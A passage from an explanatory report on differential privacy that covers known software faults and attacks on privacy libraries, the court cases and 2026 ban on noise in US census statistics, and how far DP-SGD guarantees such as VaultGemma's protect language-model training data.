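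This generator is not truly random either. Differential privacy is meant to hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Such attackers could in principle break the cipher, so the guarantee also depends on the assumption that nobody can break AES-256. Cryptographers routinely make this assumption, and it is probably among the safest in the census system.

Proofs often use continuous noise, but as *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* points out, a finite computer can't represent a sample from a continuous distribution. The production system's discrete Gaussian noise avoids this problem because a program can sample it exactly with integer arithmetic.

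The known faults in the system's software and accounting did different kinds of damage:

| Fault | Where | What it damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random-number generator | Prototype | The privacy guarantee |
| Flaws in Intel's random-number library | 2018 rehearsal | Possibly the privacy guarantee |
| Loose accounting that led to more noise than necessary | Second 2020 data file | Accuracy |
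| Conversion formula different from the one in the Bureau's paper | Production code | The description of the system |

None of these faults broke the guarantee for the published 2020 tables. But Garfinkel and Leclerc wrote before the June 2021 production run, so their account cannot rule out a fault in that run.

### Numbers that only one answer can produce

Noise hides a count only if each output could have come from either of two neighbouring databases. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, gives an example of noise that fails this test. If the noise is always an even number, however large, an attacker who knows that the true count is 522 or 523 can tell which it is by checking whether the published count is odd.

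Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause a similar leak. Programs usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the numbers a computer can store are closer together near zero than elsewhere. Mironov studied Laplace noise, which gives pure ε-differential privacy, and found that the textbook method of generating it can never produce certain outputs. Which outputs it misses depends on the true answer. All four general-purpose systems available at the time had this flaw, including some whose designers had carefully blocked other leaks.

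Developers responded with better noise generators, but *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) showed that the fixes in three libraries did not work. A calculator that keeps four significant digits can illustrate the attack. If the true count is 0 and the noise is 0.01234, the calculator shows 0.01234. If the true count is 1, it can never show that number, because the noise would have to be −0.98766, which has five digits. An attacker who sees 0.01234 therefore knows that the count is 0.

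Real computers typically keep 53 binary digits. Adding noise to 1 always gives a multiple of 2⁻⁵³, but noise smaller than 1/2 can have finer digits than that. For Laplace noise at ε = 1, the chance of a revealing output when the true count is 0 is roughly as follows:

| Size of the noise | Probability | Share of these values that a count of 1 cannot produce | Chance of a revealing output |
|---|---|---|---|
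| 1/4 to 1/2 | 17.2% | 1/2 | 8.6% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 10.4% | 3/4 | 7.8% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 5.7% | 7/8 | 5.0% |
| Below 1/16 | 6.1% | 15/16 or more | 5.8% |

The total is about 27 per cent, close to the roughly 25 per cent that Haney and colleagues report. The theorem for Laplace noise gives δ = 0, but the actual δ of such a program is at least about 0.25.

The three libraries were IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. According to slides by Desfontaines (2023), OpenDP later fixed the problem, diffprivlib offered a safe alternative only for Laplace noise, and SmartNoise Core will stay vulnerable because its developers have retired it.

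Haney and colleagues propose a general repair. Their program draws random bits until every real number consistent with those bits would round to the same floating-point number, then outputs that number. The result is the same as adding perfect noise to the true answer and rounding afterwards. Rounding is post-processing, so the original proof still applies. The census avoids the problem more simply by adding whole-number noise to whole-number counts, which leaves no fractional digits to inspect.

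### When one record changes a sum too much

The amount of noise must be proportional to a query's sensitivity, which is the most that one person's record can change the answer. If a program uses a tenth of the true sensitivity, the real ε is ten times the stated one.

For a sum of values between 1 and 2, the textbook sensitivity to adding or removing a record is 2. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022), in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, show that on a computer it can be in the millions. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 16,777,216, but only even numbers just above that. Take a dataset of 16,777,216 ones and 8,388,608 twos. If the program adds the ones first, it gets the correct total of 33,554,432. If it adds the twos first, it reaches 16,777,216, and each time it then adds a 1, it rounds the result back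 down to 16,777,216. The two orders give totals almost 17 million apart, and noise scaled to a sensitivity of 2 is too small to hide that difference.

Apart from the order of the records, there is a problem with removing one. In an example with about a billion 64-bit numbers, removing one record changes the sum by 33, when the textbook limit is 1. Integers have a different weakness. When a total passes the largest number the computer can store, it usually wraps round to the smallest, so a single record can change the answer by the full range.

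Every library that Casacuberta and colleagues studied used the textbook sensitivity. Their attacks worked on software from Google and IBM, among others. In one experiment, they correctly identified which of two datasets a program had used in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. At ε = 0.5, the setting they were testing, an attacker choosing between two equally likely datasets should be right at most 62 per cent of the time.

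These attacks need contrived datasets, so they are most dangerous in systems that let outsiders submit their own queries. An attacker there can write a query that turns ordinary records into the required numbers, with the outcome depending on one person's secret. A one-off publication such as the census doesn't let attackers submit queries.

### Leaks that bypass the noise

The proof also requires that confidential data affect the output only through the steps that add noise. Programmers can break this rule without noticing. For example, a table for a men's prison should show no women, but the Bureau cannot check the confidential records for women to decide whether a prison is for men. If it did, a single woman's record could change which cells the table is allowed to fill, and no noise would hide the change. Garfinkel and colleagues write that the Bureau might have looked at the data this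 way in the past, but that differential privacy forbids it.

A program's running time can also leak information. In *Are We There Yet?*, Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021) attacked programs that generate discrete, or whole-number, noise by simulating coin tosses until one comes up heads. More tosses mean larger noise and a longer running time, so an attacker who times the program can estimate the noise and subtract it. The attack succeeded up to 99.65 per cent of the time against a sum protected with discrete Laplace noise. Developers had adopted discrete noise to avoid the floating-point attacks, but this way of generating it introduced a timing leak.

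A timing attack requires the attacker to be able to time the program, for instance by sending it queries or renting space on the same machine. Garfinkel and Leclerc dismissed timing attacks on the census random-number generator because the Bureau trusted all the software on its machines, no other customer shared the hardware, and outsiders would not get precise timings. The same reasons apply to the program that turns random numbers into noise.

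### Twelve libraries under test

Most of these attacks took specialists a long time to find. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, February 2026) presents a tool that developers can run as a routine software test. The tool runs the program on one dataset and records the input and output of each noise-adding step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but makes each noise-adding step return its output from the first run.

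With the noisy outputs held fixed, the two runs should differ only in the inputs to the noise-adding steps. Any other difference the tool detects means confidential data have leaked into the rest of the program. The inputs to each step may differ by no more than the sensitivity stated in the code. In one example, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records the input is 6, and with four it is 8. The difference of 2 exceeds the stated sensitivity, so the test fails and identifies the faulty step.

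This version assumes that the noise-adding steps work. If developers don't trust a step, they can use a slower version of the tool, which runs the step many times on both recorded inputs and estimates the privacy loss from how well a classifier can tell the outputs apart.

Cebere and colleagues tested selected functions in 12 open-source libraries and found faults in eight:

| Library | What was wrong |
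|---|---|
| SmartNoise SDK | It clips extreme values but then calculates with the unclipped data |
| SmartNoise SQL | It omits a logarithm from a budget formula |
| dpmm | It reads the range of possible values from the confidential data |
| Private-PGM | It understates the sensitivity of a selection step |
| Synthcity | It makes a decision using a score without noise, and certain settings reduce the noise to zero |
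| Diffprivlib | It ignores the upper limit of a variable when setting the noise, and reads the list of categories from the data |
| MOSTLY AI | It counts two uses of the budget as one, and chooses some steps by looking at the data |
| Opacus | It treats the exact size of the training set as public |

The tool found no faults in the tested parts of PipelineDP, OpenDP, Jax-Privacy and Google's library. The paper's abstract gives a total of 13 privacy violations, but its summary table marks only 12 faults. One of the 12, in SmartNoise SQL, leaks nothing because it makes the software overstate the privacy loss. The Opacus error may reveal only roughly how many records there are, while the Synthcity error can publish a true value with no noise.

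The Private-PGM fault suggests that maintenance can break a privacy guarantee. The original research code had the right sensitivity, and developers apparently introduced the error when they moved the algorithm into the library. Even a correct proof and a careful, accurate review of the original code would not have protected the library's users.

The results don't give an error rate for privacy software, because the researchers stopped testing each program at the first fault and did not pick the libraries at random. A clean result means only that the tool found no fault with the datasets it tried. The tool can miss a leak that appears only with an unusual record or once in 10,000 runs. It also has to control the program's random numbers, so it cannot test software that draws them from hardware unless developers substitute a source it can control. It does not yet handle programs that run across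 many machines. The census system drew random numbers from hardware and ran across many machines, so the tool could not have tested it as it ran.

### Reviews, proofs and experiments

Developers can check privacy software by reading the code, by having a computer verify a proof about it, or by running it many times and trying to break the guarantee. The cases above suggest which errors each method is likely to catch:

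| Error | Code review | Machine-checked proof | Statistical testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | Yes, if reviewers trace the source | No, if the proof assumes perfect randomness | Unlikely, because the noise looks normal |
| Floating-point gaps | Only with specialist knowledge | Only if the proof models computer arithmetic | Only if the test examines the last digits |
| Wrong sensitivity | Sometimes | Yes, but rounding errors require a model of the arithmetic | Yes, if the test data trigger it |
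| Use of the data before noise | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, if the leak is common enough |
| Timing | Only if reviewers think of it | Only if the proof covers running time | Only if the test measures time |
| Wrong description of the method | Yes | No | Rarely |

Code review is the most flexible of the three. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) cites manual analyses showing that most implementations of the Sparse Vector Technique, a well-known algorithm, were not differentially private. But reviewers get tired and miss problems they aren't looking for. *Robustness and testing* recommends simple, modular designs and mandatory reviews, but only as part of the solution.

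A machine-checked proof can cover every possible dataset, including ones no tester would think of. Some programming languages accept a program only if they can track its sensitivity and verify its guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues point out that these languages usually assume the basic noise-adding steps are correct and have difficulty with complicated algorithms. Such a language could have rejected the doubled count in the example above, yet accepted a program with the floating-point flaw. Even a handwritten proof can be useful if it has to account for the actual arithmetic. Casacuberta and colleagues found the sensitivity errors while writing proofs for OpenDP's code.

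Statistical testing needs no proof and can reveal leaks that nobody has a theory for. When a test finds no violation, the resulting confidence applies only to the datasets and the attack that the tester tried. Annamalai and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that such a result can assure users, at a chosen level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. Testing is also useless for very small probabilities, because an event as rare as the Bureau's δ of 10⁻¹⁰ would occur on average once in ten billion runs.

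Outsiders can still run one statistical test on the census software. Swapping did not alter the 2010 block totals, so anyone can subtract them from the noisy measurements in the 2010 demonstration data to recover the noise, then compare its spread with the published settings. This would expose noise on the wrong scale in that run, but not a predictable random number generator, because noise from the Mersenne Twister would also have the right spread.

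## How did courts and the government treat the guarantee?

No court has decided whether the Census Bureau may lawfully use differential privacy. Opponents sued twice. In 2021 one court found it too early to tell whether the noise would harm anyone, and in February 2026 another found that the plaintiffs had waited too long to sue. The Commerce Department opposed both lawsuits, but in June 2026 it banned the method.

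### Too early, then too late

Alabama sued the department in March 2021, together with a member of Congress and two residents, and 16 other states supported the case. The Bureau had announced that it would deliver the redistricting data months after the legal deadline of 31 March and add noise to them. Alabama objected to both the delay and the noise. It argued that federal law entitles a state to real population counts for the areas from which it builds districts, and that the noise would make the counts false at every level below the state total.

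A three-judge court ruled in *Alabama v. Department of Commerce* on 29 June 2021, three weeks after the Bureau's committee set the final privacy budget and six weeks before the tables were released. The judges considered the predicted harm from the noise too speculative to rule on, and they refused to order an earlier release. Alabama later dropped the case, so the court never weighed the evidence about the reconstruction attack in Abowd's declaration.

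Waiting for the final data was reasonable, because a judgment based on the April data would have been about a system that the Bureau never used for the published tables. The largest error that Kenny and colleagues found in an Alabama congressional district fell by about two thirds between the April data and the final settings.

The second case, *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, began on 15 September 2025. The plaintiffs were two groups of young Republicans in Florida, some of their officers and the congressman Byron Donalds. According to the Department of Commerce's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, their original complaint attacked differential privacy and imputation. The Bureau used imputation to estimate how many people lived in dormitories, nursing homes and other group quarters that it could not count. Democracy Docket's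 *Florida Census Statistical Method Challenge* reports that the plaintiffs claimed the Bureau had systematically distorted the data by adding errors for confidentiality, and that they wanted to keep both methods out of the 2030 census.

Three judges dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had missed the time limit. The ruling was unanimous, according to the Elias Law Group, which represented retirees and students who had joined the case to defend the census. The plaintiffs filed a new complaint two weeks later. The court also dismissed that complaint, on 7 July, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*.

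The panel split in its July ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Opinion & Order* (2026). The University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026), which opened their appeal to the Supreme Court, describes the majority's reasons. The majority doubted that the Bureau's methods had caused the undercount in Florida, and it saw no remedy left now that states had redrawn their districts and held elections. It also held, as an alternative ground, that a four-year time limit had started in April 2021. Judge Merryday dissented and called the result "a legal and temporal trap".

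The plaintiffs develop that complaint in their appeal. Citing the Alabama decision, they argue that people have no case until the harm is proven, and that by then no court can repair the damage.

Plaintiffs had a limited time to challenge differential privacy in court, but they did have time. The Census Bureau released the redistricting tables on 12 August 2021, so a four-year limit counted from that day would have ended on 12 August 2025, 34 days before the plaintiffs sued. Under that limit, they could have sued at any point in the four years after the final data came out. They would have had much less time if a court refused to grant a remedy after redistricting, because states began drawing districts as soon as they had the tables.

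The appeal now challenges whole-person imputation instead of differential privacy. The plaintiffs say the Bureau used imputation to add at least 10.9 million people, or 3.4 per cent of the population. They claim that the Bureau's methods deprived Florida of a House seat, which the state missed by 171,561 people. Privacy noise cannot have contributed to the shortfall, because the Bureau published every state's total exactly as counted.

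In October 2026, the Department of Justice filed its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, asking the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans, et al. v. Howard W. Lutnick* (2026), No. 26-205, listed the case for the justices' conference of 13 November but showed no decision by 28 November. Even a win for the plaintiffs would settle only who may challenge imputation and how soon they must sue.

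Courts can judge a statistical method when a case gets that far. As the Department of Justice points out, the Supreme Court ruled in *Utah v. Evans* (2002) that the Bureau's limited use of imputation was compatible with the "actual Enumeration" that the Constitution requires. No court has made such a ruling for or against differential privacy. The lawsuit over the noisy measurements was about access to records, so it did not lead to one.

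### The order of June 2026

The ban took effect on 4 June 2026, a month before the second dismissal of the Florida case. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), known by its number as DAO 216-26, covers statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. It sorts the ways of protecting confidential data into three categories and ranks them:

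| Category | Definition in the order | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | Publishing less detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges | Preferred for every product |
| Suppression | Expressly redacting certain values | A last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability |
| Noise infusion | Adding random values to certain entries in a dataset | Forbidden for every product |

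The department bases the order on its priorities. It names accurate and objective information as a primary objective, commits to balancing accuracy with confidentiality, objectivity and relevance, and declares any use of noise inconsistent with its policies. The order does not mention differential privacy or a privacy budget, and it includes no estimate of the errors in the 2020 tables or the risk of disclosure.

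The order also does not set a level of protection. It notes that the two agencies' confidentiality laws require different amounts of protection, and it tells the agencies' directors to work with the department's lawyers to have the law evaluated separately for each product. A final clause bars any interpretation of the policy that conflicts with the Constitution or a statute. The Bureau therefore still has a duty of confidentiality under Title 13, but it has fewer ways to meet it.

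### How the Bureau applies it

In August the Census Bureau explained how it understood the order in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, which also classes swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones. Swapping exchanges real records without adding random values to them, so the order's definition did not obviously cover it.

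The Bureau therefore cannot return to its 2010 method. This is also awkward for critics of the 2020 system, because most of them measured its errors against the swapped 2010 tables, which the Bureau could not publish under the present rules.

The ban applies only to new products, and its effects vary:

| Product | What the Bureau plans |
|---|---|
| 2020 census and 2024 American Community Survey | The published data stand |
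| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027 |
| Later American Community Survey data | A gradual change of method, complete by 2029 |
| Other surveys of people and households | Risk assessments and a search for permitted methods |
| Most economic indicators | No change, because they already rely on suppression |
| Quarterly Financial Report | A return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns | A search for alternatives to noise |
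| Job statistics built from state unemployment insurance records | Noise stays where agreements with the states require it, until the parties update them |

The American Community Survey, the Bureau's large continuing survey, asks about subjects that the short census form leaves out. The order contains no transition period, but the Bureau expects to need about three years for this survey. In August the Bureau wrote that it was working to minimise delays to affected products, especially the most important ones.

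The ban has other exceptions. The Bureau can make new products from internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. Employees who write journal articles and outside researchers who publish work from the Bureau's secure data centres may use other methods if they state that the views are their own. An economist could therefore publish a differentially private table based on confidential census records that the Bureau could not publish as an official statistic.

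### The case for the ban

The Census Bureau attributes the change to concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. Part of this concern is hard to dispute. If a table gives a town's population as "520 to 529", the count in the confidential file lies in that range, but if a table protected with noise gives 523, the count may be 523 or 531, and the table does not show which.

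Rounding can also be more accurate for some figures. If all last digits are equally common, rounding a block's population to the nearest ten causes an average error of 2.5 people, about half the 4.9 that Kenny and colleagues found for the 2020 system.

The new order can also be defended on democratic grounds. An internal committee had chosen how much accuracy to give up, according to JASON without a good measure of what the public got in return. The new order was signed by the Secretary of Commerce, whom the public can hold responsible at least indirectly.

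In congressional districts, errors in the count itself were far larger than those from the noise, so the evidence does not support the broader charge that noise corrupted the 2020 census. Complaints about blocks, small towns and mixed precincts are better founded, and much of the trouble there came from post-processing. The department could have told the Bureau to publish the noisy counts nearly unchanged, as Abowd had proposed, but the order rules out everything that uses noise.

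### The case against it

Desfontaines's objection to the ban is as much about the usefulness of the data as about privacy. If he is right that differential privacy reduced accuracy the least of the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack, an agency that no longer adds noise has to publish much less or accept a greater privacy risk.

The Census Bureau concedes that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of published data, especially for small areas and population groups, where the risks to confidentiality are highest. Many of the complaints about the 2020 system concerned these same areas and groups.

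The block in Jefferson County, Alabama, from the reconstruction experiment has 16 residents, 12 of them Black. If counts were rounded to the nearest ten, the table would show 20 residents, 10 of them Black, so a block that is three-quarters Black would appear to be half Black. The count of the four other residents would round to zero. The count of one White resident would also round to zero, which would make the man whose record the researchers reconstructed much safer but remove any sign that he lives there.

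The Bureau could instead publish exact figures only for larger areas. Its freedom to do this for redistricting is limited because federal law lets states specify the areas for which they need population counts. It could also publish less detail on age or race, but courts and the Justice Department use the racial figures to enforce the Voting Rights Act.

### What coarse tables can still reveal

Dwork and her co-signers, who described the ban as a privacy emergency, made a more basic objection. Their example of two towns, in which combined totals give away one brewery's workforce, also helps to show how far suppression and rounding can prevent this. With invented numbers, suppose the four firms employ this many people:

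| | Brewery | Bottling company | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 42 | 25 | 67 |
| South Bend | 61 | 33 | 94 |
| Both towns | 103 | 58 | 161 |

The agency publishes only totals for two or more firms. One of them covers the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, which employ 42 + 33 = 75 people. A competitor adds the breweries' total to this one and subtracts the total for South Bend:

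103 + 75 − 94 = 84.

This is twice the workforce of the North Bend brewery, which is therefore 42.

Suppressing the total for South Bend does not help if the agency publishes the totals for North Bend and the county, because 161 − 67 still gives 94. The agency has to find and remove every other combination of figures that gives the same answer. That is manageable for four firms, but the 2010 census tables contained billions of statistics.

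Rounding makes the answer less exact. To the nearest ten, the three totals become 100, 80 and 90. The real totals lie in the ranges 95 to 104, 75 to 84, and 85 to 94, so the brewery employs between 38 and 51 people. If the agency also publishes rounded totals for North Bend (70) and for the two privately owned firms (90), the competitor can rule out any number above 46. Each new table may shrink the range further, and the agency has no general rule for predicting by how much.

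A competitor could combine noisy totals in the same way. But because privacy losses add up, if the agency had chosen a firm as the unit of privacy, it could state in advance a limit on how much all the totals together could reveal about one firm.

Coarsening has no such limit under the definition of differential privacy. For example, a table could give the number of 52-year-old women in Jessie's town, rounded to the nearest ten. If there are 522 others, the table shows 520 with or without Jessie, and it reveals nothing about her even to someone who knows all the others. But if there are 524 others, the table shows 530 with Jessie and 520 without her, and that person learns her age with certainty. One output then has a probability of 1 under one database and 0 under its neighbour, so the definition fails for every finite ε and every δ below 1. This happens for one of the ten possible last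 digits, and which towns it affects depends on the confidential data.

Despite that failure, rounded tables may be safe in practice. Hardly anyone knows the ages of 524 women in a town, and a real attacker may learn nothing useful from a few coarse tables. The 2020 guarantee was not strong against an attacker who knew that many ages either. The proven limit on that attacker's success rate was about 70 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. But outsiders could calculate that limit, argue that it was too high and ask the Bureau to lower it. The order contains no such figure, and the Bureau has not yet published one for the methods that will replace noise.

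The department could reject the method without finding a fault in the proof. The proof limited what the tables could reveal, but most complaints were about errors in the counts, which no privacy proof could address. Publishing the privacy budget even helped the critics, because an ε of 19.61 looked alarming and the Bureau had never published a figure for the distortion from swapping.

### The 2030 census

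The Bureau plans to publish demonstration data in mid-2027 and to use the public's comments in its decisions about tests and the 2030 census. In September 2026 the administration proposed excluding noncitizens without green cards from the count and dropping the questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the form, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*.

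Without race and ethnicity, the 2,016 combinations in the redistricting table would shrink to 16 (eight living arrangements times two age groups). The Bureau's reconstruction attack, which tried to infer race and ethnicity, would have no target, though other tables could still expose family relationships. States and courts would lose the census figures they use to judge whether a map dilutes a minority's votes.

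One of the Bureau's stated aims for 2030 is to better assess and communicate disclosure risks. It could start by attacking the 2027 demonstration tables as it attacked the 2010 tables, and publishing how often the attack was right about people who differ from their neighbours. Users could then compare the loss of detail with the measured risk, at least for that attack.

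## What privacy guarantees do developers give for trained models?

The ban applies only to two statistical agencies, so companies that train AI models can still use differential privacy. A few do, because a model can leak its training data much as a table can leak census records. Language models sometimes repeat training text word for word, including personal details. An attacker may also be able to tell whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference).

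The same definition applies to model training. The randomised procedure M is the whole training run, the database is the training data, and the output is the finished model. Anything people later do with the model is post-processing, so a single guarantee covers all their queries.

### How private training works

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It calculates a gradient for each training example, which is a list with one number per parameter that shows how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error on that example. For each batch of examples, ordinary training averages the gradients and uses the result to change the parameters a little. An unusual example can have a very large gradient, and ordinary training doesn't limit how much that one record can affect the model.

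The standard remedy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which dates from 2016. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. Each example enters it with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Calculate the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
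3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and use the result to update the parameters.
6. Repeat for T steps, then calculate ε from q, σ and T for a chosen δ.

If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The Census Bureau did not need this step because one person can change a count by at most 1. A gradient has no built-in limit, so the developer must set one before deciding how much noise to add.

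The last step is the privacy accounting, which counts the random choice of batches, as well as the noise, as protection. Jessie's record cannot affect a batch that doesn't include it, and the attacker doesn't know which batches include it.

### Google's claim for VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that anyone can download. Google used DP-SGD for all of its pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

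The published settings show how training produces the guarantee. The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with an average of 517,989 sequences per batch, so each sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch and was used in about four steps. For each of the billion parameters, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping limit, which is the length of the largest gradient that one sequence could contribute. The full noise vector was roughly 19,000 times as long as that limit. The model could learn only because the gradients from the half a million sequences in a batch pointed partly in the same direction.

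For a single sequence, the guarantee is strong. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it limits an attacker's success rate to e² × 0.01, or about 7.4 per cent, compared with the proven limit of 69.8 per cent for the census redistricting data. The guarantee is weaker in its δ, which is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. A δ of that size would formally allow a procedure that publishes one random sequence in full, though DP-SGD does not do that.

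Google also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. The model never did, even when Google accepted near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some of its training text.

Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, says the method's purpose is "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples" and that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". The differential privacy theorem only limits leakage, and it applies to sequences rather than to the people privacy law protects.

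### A person can appear in many sequences

In the blog post *VaultGemma*, two of the developers, Sinha and McKenna (2025), explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. Users want the model to provide the capital of France, but the same rule applies to Jessie's home address if it appears on ten web pages.

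As with a family in the census, the limit for several sequences together comes from multiplying ε by their number:

| Sequences about Jessie | Combined ε | Limit on an attacker's success at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.074 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.546 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 7 | 14 | above 0.9999 |

With three sequences, the guarantee already rules out almost nothing. The table leaves out δ, which also grows but stays small. These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage may be much lower.

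Jessie can appear more than once without being well known. Google included documents from its better sources up to seven times, and those from most sources fewer than three times. Each copy is a separate unit under its guarantee. Google also split long documents into several sequences, so one private letter on one web page could count as several units.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, repeated Google's test with 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model that Google trained on the same data without differential privacy, completed 10.9 per cent. Private training appears to have reduced memorisation of repeated text by less than a third, and the difference in size may explain part of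 that reduction. The researchers did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm how often it contained each passage. Their result is compatible with both Google's theorem and Google's test, since most of the million samples in Google's test were probably text that occurs only once or twice.

A developer can instead make the unit a person by treating everything one user contributed as a single record. Sinha and McKenna agree that this is better where the data show which user wrote what, but text from the web usually doesn't. Even if it did, a guarantee for each author would cover what Jessie wrote, but not what a newspaper and three neighbours wrote about her.

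### Data outside the guarantee

Many developers use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, a shorter second stage that adapts an existing model to a particular task. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. If the model memorised someone's phone number during pretraining, private fine-tuning does not remove it. The *VaultGemma* report warns that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security".

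Developers have a strong reason to work this way. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, reproduce results for CIFAR-10, a standard test in which a model sorts small images into ten classes:

| ε (at δ = 10⁻⁵) | Accuracy, trained only on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, pretrained on ImageNet without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
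| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

At ε = 1, pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adds 38 percentage points. The privacy guarantee does not cover the people in those photographs. If the pretraining data are public and harmless, this is a sensible way to protect a hospital's records. It is more questionable for a language model, because text on the open web contains much that its subjects never meant to publish.

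A user of VaultGemma can make the opposite mistake and assume that Google's guarantee covers data added in fine-tuning. If a company fine-tunes the model on customer emails with ordinary training, the guarantee still holds for the pretraining data, because fine-tuning is post-processing with respect to those data. The emails, however, have no privacy guarantee. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented a way to use DP-SGD for fine-tuning too and defined the threat as the extraction of specific fine-tuning datasets.

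Privacy accounting can also miss information revealed within a single project. Developers try many settings before the final run, and if they choose the best ones using results from the private data, the choice itself reveals something about that data. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* therefore requires that the selection of settings also satisfy differential privacy. For VaultGemma, Google trained seven models for each configuration to find the best learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and five more to see how results improved with longer training. The published ε is for the final run. If the trial runs used the same text, the total privacy loss is higher, though choosing among a handful of settings probably reveals very little about any one sequence.

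VaultGemma also uses an existing tokenizer that Google built without differential privacy. A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Like the Bureau's exact state totals, its vocabulary of about 256,000 entries falls outside the formal guarantee, and it could reveal something about the model's training text if the tokenizer was trained on some of the same text.

### When the batches are not random

DP-SGD's accounting usually assumes that the program draws each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the data once and go through them in order, which is faster and keeps all batches the same size. Shuffling uses each record exactly once per pass over the data. Independent draws with the same average batch size would leave a given record out of the whole pass about 37 per cent of the time, and that chance of omission lowers the calculated ε. Lynn Chua and co-authors reported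 in 2024 that some developers shuffled their data but published the ε for random draws.

VaultGemma's settings show how much the guarantee can depend on this assumption. If the program had used the same noise but gone through the data in a fixed order that the attacker knew, the attacker could focus on the four steps that included the target sequence. In each step, the sequence can shift the total by up to 1/0.614, or 1.63, standard deviations of the noise, and the four shifts combine to 1.63 × √4, or 3.26, standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the attacker would succeed about 82 per cent of the time, compared with a limit of 7.4 per cent for random batches. A shuffled order that stays secret is at least as safe as a known order, but it is hard to calculate how much safer.

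Sinha and McKenna write that Google first loaded VaultGemma's data in uniform batches, then switched to random sampling to get the best guarantee with the least noise. The program keeps batches the same size by padding small ones with empty entries and trimming large ones, and the accounting method allows for this. No one could tell from the published ε and δ alone which sampling method Google used.

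### A correction to the standard proof

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) argues that many published guarantees are wrong for a different reason. The standard proof covers the noisy total from step 4 but not the division in step 5. This is safe if the divisor is a fixed public number, but in several programs it depends on the number of examples in the dataset or the batch. Removing Jessie's record then changes the divisor, which also changes the amount of noise in the update.

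If a dataset has either four or five examples and the program uses all of them in every step, dividing by 5 makes the noise 20 per cent smaller than dividing by 4. An attacker who knows the other gradients can subtract them and measure the remaining noise. A model with 26,010 parameters provides 26,010 noise values to measure, so the attacker can easily tell the two cases apart, even if Jessie's gradient is zero. The leak grows with the number of parameters, whereas model size makes no difference in the standard analysis.

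Wang and colleagues tested four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, a popular library from Meta. All four leaked more than the standard proof allows. But the tests covered only one training step on datasets of four or five examples, because larger tests would have taken too much computing power.

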